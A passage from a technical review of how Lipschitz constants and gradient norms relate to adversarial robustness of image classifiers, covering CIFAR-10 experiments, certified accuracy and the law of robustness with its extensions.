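| C | 1.8 at every point | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 100% |

The maximum makes A look 25 times worse than B, although the attack fools A at only one point in 10,000. The mean ranks B ahead of C because B's many flat points offset its steep ones in the average. The 95% quantile correctly ranks B last.

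If every point has a margin of 1, robust accuracy at attack size $\varepsilon$ is the share of gradient norms below $1/\varepsilon$, so the relevant quantile depends on the attack size. The robustness ranking of two models can therefore change as $\varepsilon$ grows. When margins differ, the natural summary is the distribution of each point's margin divided by its gradient norm. Rescaling the logits does not change this ratio. In a real network, the ratio only estimates the safe radius.

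The maximum is more relevant if an attacker can choose which image to alter, because a single steep input, like the one classifier A has, may be enough for an attack to succeed.

Averaging certified radii can also favor an inaccurate classifier. Béthune and colleagues define the mean certifiable robustness of a two-class network with Lipschitz constant 1 as its average certified radius, counting the radius as negative where the network is wrong. They prove that the classifier with the highest mean can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the two classes don't overlap, because a few correctly classified examples with very large radii can outweigh many errors with small ones.

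### Six CIFAR-10 networks

In 2018, Finlay and colleagues published gradient norms and attack results for six CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. Four were trained with a penalty on the average gradient norm of the loss, and three of these also had a penalty on the largest gradient norm in each batch. In the table, the numbers after "average" and "maximum" are the penalty weights. The median attack distance is the Euclidean size of the perturbation at which attacks fooled the network on half the test images.

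| Training | Error without attack | Error at distance 0.1 | Median attack distance | Maximum Jacobian norm | Mean Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.07% | 53.98% | 0.09 | 13.70 | 0.37 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 3.87% | 23.26% | 0.19 | 6.27 | 0.21 |
| Average 0.01 | 3.58% | 13.54% | 0.30 | 5.22 | 0.11 |
| Average 0.01, maximum 0.1 | 4.13% | 12.52% | 0.31 | 2.14 | 0.10 |
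| Average 0.1, maximum 0.1 | 5.37% | 10.31% | 0.48 | 8.93 | 0.47 |
| Average 0.1, maximum 1 | 5.98% | 10.95% | 0.52 | 4.87 | 0.46 |

The first four rows fit the idea that a smaller constant means more robustness. The maximum norm falls from 13.70 to 2.14, while the median attack distance rises from 0.09 to 0.31. Finlay and colleagues used the ratios of the norms to predict that the fourth network would be between 3.4 and 6.4 times as robust as the undefended one. The actual factor was 3.4.

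But the third and fourth rows suggest that the maximum was not what mattered. The penalty on the maximum reduced it by more than half, from 5.22 to 2.14, yet the median distance rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. The mean norm hardly changed either.

The last two rows do not follow the pattern. The most robust network has a maximum norm of 4.87, more than twice that of the fourth network, and its mean norm of 0.46 is higher than the undefended network's 0.37. The same prediction gives this network a factor of 2.8 from the maximum and 0.8 from the mean, so by the mean it should be less robust than the undefended network, but its actual median distance is 5.8 times as large.

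Differences in margin or logit scale could explain this. If the typical distance to the boundary is roughly the margin divided by the gradient norm, the last network's typical margin would have to be about seven times the undefended network's. The undefended network may also be much steeper on the way to the boundary than at the images, which would make its mean norm misleadingly low. Finlay and colleagues did not hold the logit scale or margins fixed, so these explanations can't be separated using their table. The table does show that neither the maximum nor the mean gradient norm reliably ranks networks by robustness, even when they share an architecture and test images.

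Lipschitz estimates are even less reliable for comparing robustness across data sets. Their undefended CIFAR-100 network had a maximum Jacobian norm of 1.89, about a seventh of the CIFAR-10 network's, but its median attack distance was 0.047, roughly half the CIFAR-10 network's.

The ranking also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Under pixelwise changes of up to 8/255, all six CIFAR-10 networks misclassified more than 90% of the images. A change of that size to every pixel value has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the best median distance in the table. Finlay and colleagues compared their fifth network with one that another group had trained on multi-step pixelwise attacks. Under the pixelwise attack, the other group's network had an error rate of 54.2%, compared with 91.6% for the fifth network. At a Euclidean distance of 0.39, the other group's network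 had an error rate above 90%, and the fifth network's was 37.2%. Because the order reversed, no single Lipschitz constant could have ranked the two networks correctly for both attacks.

### Does a small constant limit what a network can learn?

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proves, as Yang and colleagues do, that well-separated classes allow a robust classifier with a small Lipschitz constant. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in Euclidean distance, so in principle a classifier could protect them against perturbations of up to half that length. Huster and colleagues add that the function in their proof would probably do badly on new images. Researchers often credit the paper with a broader argument than it makes, that robust classifiers must be crude because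 robustness requires a small constant and a small constant prevents a network from learning complicated decisions.

Their objection is to the product of layer norms as a bound on the constant. The function $|x|$ has constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The product of the layer norms is 2, and Huster and colleagues prove that for pixelwise perturbations no ReLU network can represent this function with a smaller product. More generally, they take the network's slope along a line through the input space and add the sizes of all its changes to the absolute slopes at the two ends. This total is at most twice the product of the layer norms. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and $-1$ and $n$ turns has a total of $2n+2$, so the product is at least $n+1$. With ten turns, the product gives a Lipschitz bound of at least 11 although the true constant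 is 1, so the certified radius is at most one eleventh of what the true constant would give.

A penalty on the product therefore discourages bends as well as steepness. In experiments on handwritten digits, increasing the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but beyond a point it stopped helping and reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. Adding layers brought little benefit.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, traced the problem to the ReLU. A ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, and if no layer can stretch its input, later layers can't restore the lost gradient. They prove that a ReLU network must be linear if every weight matrix has Euclidean norm at most 1 and the network's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. They replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values in small groups. Sorting only changes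 the order of the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. To compute $|x|$, the first layer produces $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, GroupSort puts the smaller value first, and the last layer subtracts the first from the second and divides by $\sqrt2$. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1. They also prove that GroupSort networks with norm-constrained weights can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 as closely as desired.

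A better bound can also solve the problem without replacing the ReLU. Fazlyab and colleagues split the activation into a linear part and a remainder. For a ReLU this is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|.$$

In the network for $|x|$, the linear parts of the two ReLUs cancel, and the remainder contributes half the product of the layer norms, so the bound is exactly 1. For deeper networks, the method's bound never exceeds the product of the layer norms.

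Béthune and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant does not limit classification. They tested GroupSort networks with constants of at most 1. One reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, so the constraint did not stop it from learning a highly irregular decision boundary. With a suitable loss temperature $\tau$, a small network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default temperature, $\tau=1$, at which the loss for these networks rewards large margins even when that means more errors.

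The new architecture and the tighter bound address the objection from Huster and colleagues because they reduce the factor by which the layer product exceeds the network's true Lipschitz constant. The rescaling argument alone would not have done so, because dividing a ReLU network's logits by its true constant also divides the layer product by that number, leaving the factor unchanged.

These experiments also show that the constant alone is a poor measure of robustness. Béthune and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with constants of at most 1, varying only the loss and its settings. The networks ranged from accurate but fragile to less accurate but more robust. The signed distance function is the most robust of the classifiers with the highest possible accuracy. Its output is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its gradient norm is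 1 almost everywhere, and its certified radius is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Another classifier with the same gradient norm may have its boundary much closer to the data.

### Local constants and accuracy under attack

Local constants should be more informative, because they describe the region an attacker can reach. In 2020, Yang and colleagues searched within the attack radius around each test image for the steepest slope of the network's output, then averaged these slopes over the test set. These are their results for CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack of up to 0.031 per pixel:

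| Training | Average local constant | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 6 | 13.05 | 48.58% |
| Robust self-training, weight 0.5 | 20.67 | 39.58% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 22.42 | 46.63% |
| Robust self-training, weight 1 | 23.15 | 40.89% |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 23.80 | 41.75% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 43.51% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 28.01 | 43.66% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 21.32% |
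| Local linearity penalty | 94.68 | 22.05% |
| Ordinary training | 425.71 | 0.00% |

Yang and colleagues describe the two quantities as mostly correlated. The rank correlation for these ten networks is $-0.68$, where $-1$ would mean that a smaller constant always goes with higher accuracy. But most of this correlation comes from the difference between the seven networks trained with multi-step attacks and the other three. Among those seven, the correlation is only $-0.11$. The gradient-penalty network has almost the same constant as TRADES with weight 1, but less than half its accuracy under attack.

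A larger reversal occurred on a subset of ImageNet, where TRADES with weight 1 had an average constant of 2,145 and kept 79.90% accuracy, while the gradient-penalty network had a constant of 887 and kept 62.14%. On handwritten digits, the network with the smallest constant in the smaller of two architectures, 2.87, ranked only seventh of ten in accuracy under attack. It was also less accurate on unperturbed digits, at 97.54% compared with about 99% for the others.

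The relationship is much more consistent when only one part of the training changes. Yang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on each of two data sets, then retrained them with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In nine of the ten pairs of networks with and without dropout, the local constant and the accuracy under attack moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. In the tenth pair, accuracy was zero both times. The networks in each pair share a loss, architecture and data, so the logit scale probably differs less within a pair than between training methods.

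Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, used the same average local constant to design ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. Their ensembles were usually more robust than single networks, but the constant did not determine how much more robust they were. On handwritten digits, a five-layer network with a constant of 12.45 kept 48.35% accuracy under a multi-step attack, while an ensemble with a constant of 12.41 kept 56.2%. Two other ensembles, with constants of 6.40 and 7.20, kept 78.8% and 38.29% respectively.

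Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a verifier can prove the network classifies correctly under any allowed perturbation, has a similar relationship with the constant. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) trained nine digit classifiers with different depths and widths. The network with the smallest constant, 68.9, had a certified accuracy of 87.1%, and the one with the largest, 102.5, had 58.2%. Depth complicates the comparison, because their verifier bounds each layer's outputs in turn and its errors can build up over the layers. In a separate test, penalising large weights reduced a four-layer network's constant to 40.1, but its certified accuracy was 84.1%, below the 86.4% of a two-layer network with constant 76.0. Abuduweili and Liu acknowledge that robustness also depends on margins, which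 they left out.

Results from 2025 show why attacks and certificates can rank the same networks differently. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* replaces some of a network's ReLUs with linear functions, which a verifier can handle exactly. It compares three versions of a small CIFAR-10 network under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel:

| Training | Local constant | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
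|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 65.95 | 80.13% | 36.7% | 63.00% |
| Certified training | 20.82 | 61.47% | 49.5% | 51.78% |
| Grafting | 16.63 | 71.09% | 52.0% | 56.44% |

Certified accuracy rises as the constant falls, but the network with the largest constant has the highest accuracy under attack. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between these two measurements, apart from sampling error from running the verifier on only the first 1,000 test images. For the adversarially trained network, that range is 36.7% to 63.0%, so it could be the most or the least robust of the three. A smaller constant made robustness easier to prove, but these measurements don't show whether it made the network more robust.

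## How does the constant itself change with training data, dimension and model size?

Adding training points changes the learned function and therefore its Lipschitz constant, while adding test points improves the estimate of the constant for a given function. Khromov and Singh took the maximum over the training set, so when that set grows, their estimate reflects both a changed model and a maximum over more points. Taking the maximum over a fixed test set separates these effects.

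Theory predicts that the Lipschitz constant of a fixed-size model that fits noisy labels grows with the number of training points. A larger model can fit the same labels with a smaller constant. In experiments, the measured steepness falls as the network grows, but only once the network is large enough to fit its training data.

### Nearby points with different labels

If a model fits two training points exactly, its constant is at least the slope between them:

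$$L\ge\frac{|y_1-y_2|}{\|x_1-x_2\|}.$$

Without noise, the labels are values of the target function, so this slope can't exceed the target's Lipschitz constant, however many points there are. With noise, two labels can differ by a fixed amount no matter how close the inputs are, so the bound grows as the points get closer together.

The dimension $d$ determines how fast they crowd. Among $n$ random points there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and the probability that a given pair lies within a small distance $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. The expected number of pairs that close reaches 1 when $r$ is of order $n^{-2/d}$, so the closest pair forces a slope of order $n^{2/d}$. A model that may miss a few labels can ignore the closest pairs, but it still faces the typical spacing between neighbours, which is of order $n^{-1/d}$. Multiplying the number of training points by 100 has these effects:

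| Dimension | Slope forced by the closest pair | Slope forced by typical neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times larger | 10 times larger |
| 10 | 2.5 times larger | 1.6 times larger |
| 784 | 1.2% larger | 0.6% larger |

By McShane's extension theorem, the steepest slope between any two training points is the smallest Lipschitz constant possible for a single-output function that fits all the training points. This minimum is small in high dimension. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) point out in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that random points on a sphere of radius 1 in dimension $d$ are almost always at least 1 apart, unless their number grows faster than any power of $d$. If the labels are $1$ and $-1$, the slope between any two points is then at most 2.

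A simple variant of their construction reaches that value. The function has a cone of radius $1/2$ and height $y_i$ centered on each training point $x_i$, and is zero everywhere else. The cones don't overlap, so the function fits every label, even a random one, with a constant of 2. But specifying it requires the position and label of every point. For a dataset the size of MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits in 784 dimensions, that takes $60{,}000\times785$ numbers, or about 47 million.

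### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke asked how smooth a fit can be when the model has fewer parameters than that. Their law of robustness applies to any class of functions with $p$ real parameters, provided that the parameters are at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$ and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly. The labels must contain noise, with average variance $\sigma^2>0$. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average on most inputs:

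$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for some constant $c$. Points spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property, and so do Gaussian points scaled to a length of about 1.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

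where the sign $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. An error below $\sigma^2$ means that the function has fitted some of the noise.

The proof idea is easiest to see with random labels of $1$ and $-1$ and a single function with constant $L$, chosen before the data is drawn. The function's values stay close to their average, so the set of inputs where it equals $1$ and the set where it equals $-1$ can't both be large. At least one of them has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Roughly half the labels have each sign, so to fit them all, about $n/2$ inputs must land in that unlikely set. This happens with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent.

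A class of $N$ functions has $N$ chances to fit, which raises the probability to at most $Ne^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters is infinite, but a fine grid of parameter values approximates every function in it, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is about $p$, up to a logarithmic factor. The probability that any function in the class fits is therefore at most about

$$e^{\,p-nd/L^2},$$

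which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

With $n=60{,}000$ and $d=784$, the product $nd$ is about 47 million:

| Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per training point) | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

Four times as many training points double the bound, and four times as many parameters halve it. The law is nearly the best possible of its kind. Bubeck and Sellke match it along most of the curve by projecting the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions and then fitting them as above, which takes about $p$ parameters. The bound still applies to a pruned network, with the number of nonzero parameters in place of $p$, up to a logarithmic factor. It no longer applies if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise.

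The numbers in the table show scaling, not guaranteed minimums. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) derives explicit constants, and its bound has a leading factor of $\varepsilon/512$. Even with $c=1$ and the most favourable values of everything else, the guaranteed minimum for a million parameters is below 0.007 instead of 6.9.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks from 2018, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The digits probably vary in far fewer than 784 ways, so they replaced $d$ with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and predicted that 1 to 10 million parameters would be needed. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of 2021 had between 100 million and a billion. They call this comparison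 highly speculative. The effective dimension may be off by a factor of ten, which makes it easier for the prediction to match the experiments, and accuracy under attack isn't the quantity in the theorem.

### Other data, weights and losses

Real images need not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded region. Without the factor $\sqrt d$, the bound for 60,000 points and a million parameters falls from 6.9 to 0.24. They conclude that about $n$ parameters, rather than $nd$, may be enough for a smooth fit. The weaker lower bound allows such a fit but doesn't show that one exists.

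They also prove a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ on the Lipschitz constant, which holds for every class of functions, however many parameters it has. This rate comes from the spacing between neighbouring points. For $d=784$ and 60,000 points, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.01, so the bound has no practical effect. When $n$ grows faster than exponentially in $d$, however, the bound grows too, and adding parameters cannot keep the constant small.

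Peter's result covers data between these two cases, where the probability of a deviation larger than $t$ falls like $e^{-t}$ instead of $e^{-t^2}$. An example is a vector of independent Laplace coordinates, which have heavier tails than Gaussian ones. The bound keeps the order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ up to a limit of at most about 16 parameters per training point, then weakens to about $n\sqrt d/p$. Peter shows that no stronger bound holds for some data of this kind when there are far more parameters than points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the weaker bound falls to 1 at 1.7 million parameters in the MNIST example, compared with 47 million under isoperimetry.

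The limit on the size of the parameters is also necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. Two-layer networks do not need this limit. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden units that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to one logarithmic factor, whatever its weights. Up to the same factor, this settles a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for piecewise linear activations.

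Shmalo's proof uses the fact that each hidden unit bends the function along a flat boundary, and that bends along different boundaries can't cancel. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slope can't change by more than $2L$ at any boundary, however large the weights are. The bound therefore depends on the number of distinct boundaries, and duplicate units don't lower it.

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that work published in 2025 extended the law to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses. It also connects the law to error under attack. If a model has constant $L$ and a mean squared training error of $R$, its training error under perturbations of size $\rho$ is at most $(\sqrt R+L\rho)^2$. Its average error on new data can't fall below the noise level $\sigma^2$,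 with or without an attack. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $R=0.04$, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the error under attack is at most 0.09 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data. A model that fits noise smoothly can therefore look robust on the training set but be inaccurate on new data.

### Random features and tangent kernels

Having enough parameters doesn't ensure that training finds a smooth fit. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) shows this for two simplified models. Its measure of robustness is the gradient norm at a random test point, multiplied by the norm of the input so that the scale of the data doesn't matter. This is closer to a test-set estimate than the supremum in the universal law is.

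A random-features model is a two-layer network in which training adjusts only the output weights and leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values. For a broad class of smooth activations, the measure grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$ no matter how many hidden units the model has, even though adding units drives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ towards zero. The result assumes more hidden units than training points and an $n$ well below $d^{3/2}$.

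The neural tangent kernel model replaces a network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. If the activation is even (it gives the same output for $z$ and $-z$), the measure is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so this model becomes robust at about the size the law requires. This bound applies to typical test points and does not limit the gradient at the steepest input.

Bombari and colleagues tested random features models on 1,000-dimensional Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 400 to 1,600 training points. Their negative result doesn't cover the even activation $z^2$. The measured sensitivity was much larger for $\tanh z$ than for $z^2$, so two models of the same size trained on the same data can differ greatly in steepness.

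### Experiments on network width

In 2023, two groups independently measured how input gradients change as a network gets wider. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained networks of 64 different widths and computed the root mean square of the Jacobian norms over the training points. Khromov and Singh took the maximum of the norms instead. In both studies, the measured value rises with width, peaks near the width at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls. The test error follows a similar curve, which researchers call double descent.

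The model size at the peak is the interpolation threshold. Gamba and colleagues identified it as the smallest width at which the model classified every training image correctly. Khromov and Singh calculated it by setting the number of parameters equal to the number of equations the fit has to satisfy.

| Study | Network and data | Widths | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamba and colleagues | convolutional, CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels | 1 to 64 | width 14, about 76,000 parameters |
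| Gamba and colleagues | ResNet18, same data | 1 to 64 | width 5, about 69,000 parameters |
| Khromov and Singh | convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 5 to 60 | between widths 11 and 12, about 50,000 parameters |
| Khromov and Singh | one hidden layer, 4,000 digit-like signals | 16 to 131,072 | width 80, 4,000 parameters |
| Khromov and Singh | same, trained on squared error | 16 to 65,536 | width 800, 40,000 parameters |

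The last threshold is ten times the one above it because a network trained with squared error has to match ten outputs per signal. Gamba and colleagues also found the peak in vision transformers, and in the gradient of the loss for transformers that translate text. For their convolutional networks and ResNets, the peak also appeared on test images and random noise.

The maxima given earlier for six of Khromov and Singh's CIFAR-10 networks give an idea of the height of the peak. The last column shows the law's scaling for 50,000 images with 3,072 input values:

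| Width | Parameters | Largest Jacobian norm over training images | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 | 124 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 | 89 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 | 63 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 | 32 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 | 21 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 | 16 |

Only relative changes are comparable, since the outputs are logits and the inputs don't have length 1. Below the threshold, the law's scaling falls while the measured maximum rises fivefold. The law doesn't apply to networks too small to fit the noise, which can remain fairly flat. From width 10 to width 40, the measured maximum falls by a factor of 7 and the law's scaling by a factor of 4.

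Training time may explain part of the peak. The largest Jacobian norm grows during training, by a factor of 63 in one of Khromov and Singh's networks. Gamba and colleagues observed that networks near the threshold fitted their data slowly and kept getting steeper, while wide networks fitted quickly and their steepness then levelled off. Differences in logit scale could also contribute, because cross-entropy rewards ever larger logits. They can't be the whole explanation, though, because Khromov and Singh found the same pattern with squared error, where the labels fix the scale of the outputs.

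### Label noise

Khromov and Singh also trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels. At every noise level, the largest Jacobian norm rose and then fell with width. The peak moved to wider networks as the noise increased.

For a network of fixed width, more noise first raised the maximum and then lowered it. The rise agrees with the law, since a perfect fit has $\varepsilon=\sigma^2$, which makes the bound proportional to $\sigma$. Khromov and Singh explain the fall with a thought experiment in which the labels are random and the network is too small to memorise them. Its best prediction is then the average label everywhere, and a constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The widest networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

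More training data should have a similar effect on a network of fixed size. If the peak stays where the number of parameters equals the number of training points, a network with 100,000 parameters is past the peak with 50,000 noisy images and at the peak with 100,000. With many more images, the network can no longer fit the noise, and its constant may fall again.

### What sampled gradients can say about the law

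The law and a test-set maximum both give lower bounds on the supremum of the gradient norm, so they can't contradict each other. If the law guaranteed a constant of at least 6.9 and the test-set maximum were 3, the maximum would be too low by at least about 57%. Only a proven upper bound below the law's minimum could refute the law. In practice, the explicit minimum is too small to reveal an underestimate or for an upper bound to fall below it.

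A sample can completely miss the steepness that noise creates, as it does with the cones from the beginning of this section. New random points on the sphere also lie at least 1 from every training point, so they fall outside all the cones, where the gradient is zero. The largest gradient norm on the test set is therefore zero, although the Lipschitz constant is 2. Rounding off the tips makes the gradient zero at the training points too and raises the constant only slightly.

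Averages are even less suitable for testing the law. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels even when its average squared gradient norm is exponentially small in the dimension. The root mean square that Gamba and colleagues measured could therefore fall with width while the supremum stayed the same. The maxima from Khromov and Singh are better evidence about the law.

A trend in the measured maxima reflects the true constants only if each maximum captures a similar share of its network's constant. This may not hold across networks of different widths, because random sampling missed far more of the constant in the larger networks that Nazarov and colleagues tested. If the missed share grows with width, the measured maxima would fall even if the constant stayed the same. But to explain the whole drop from 756 to 106, the captured share would have to shrink sevenfold,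 for example from 80% to 11%.

Both groups also found that the product of the layer bounds peaks near the threshold and then falls. Missed inputs can't cause this pattern, because the product is computed from the weights alone. But how far the product exceeds the constant may vary with width. Proving that the constant falls would require an upper bound for a wide network that is smaller than the maximum measured at the peak. If a network wider than 10 had a proven bound of 500, its constant would be smaller than the width-10 network's, whatever the samples missed.

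To avoid the problem of logit scale in classifiers, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that if a classifier from a finite class fits noisy labels too well, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, where $p \ge n$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. In high dimension, a large average distance therefore again requires about $nd$ parameters. The theorem also covers networks with rounded weights or units whose output jumps, which may have no finite Lipschitz constant.

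In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary increased with network width and followed the same pattern as test accuracy, while traditional measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative. This is the most direct evidence so far that wider classifiers have decision boundaries further from typical inputs. The average can still rise while a few inputs remain very close to the boundary.
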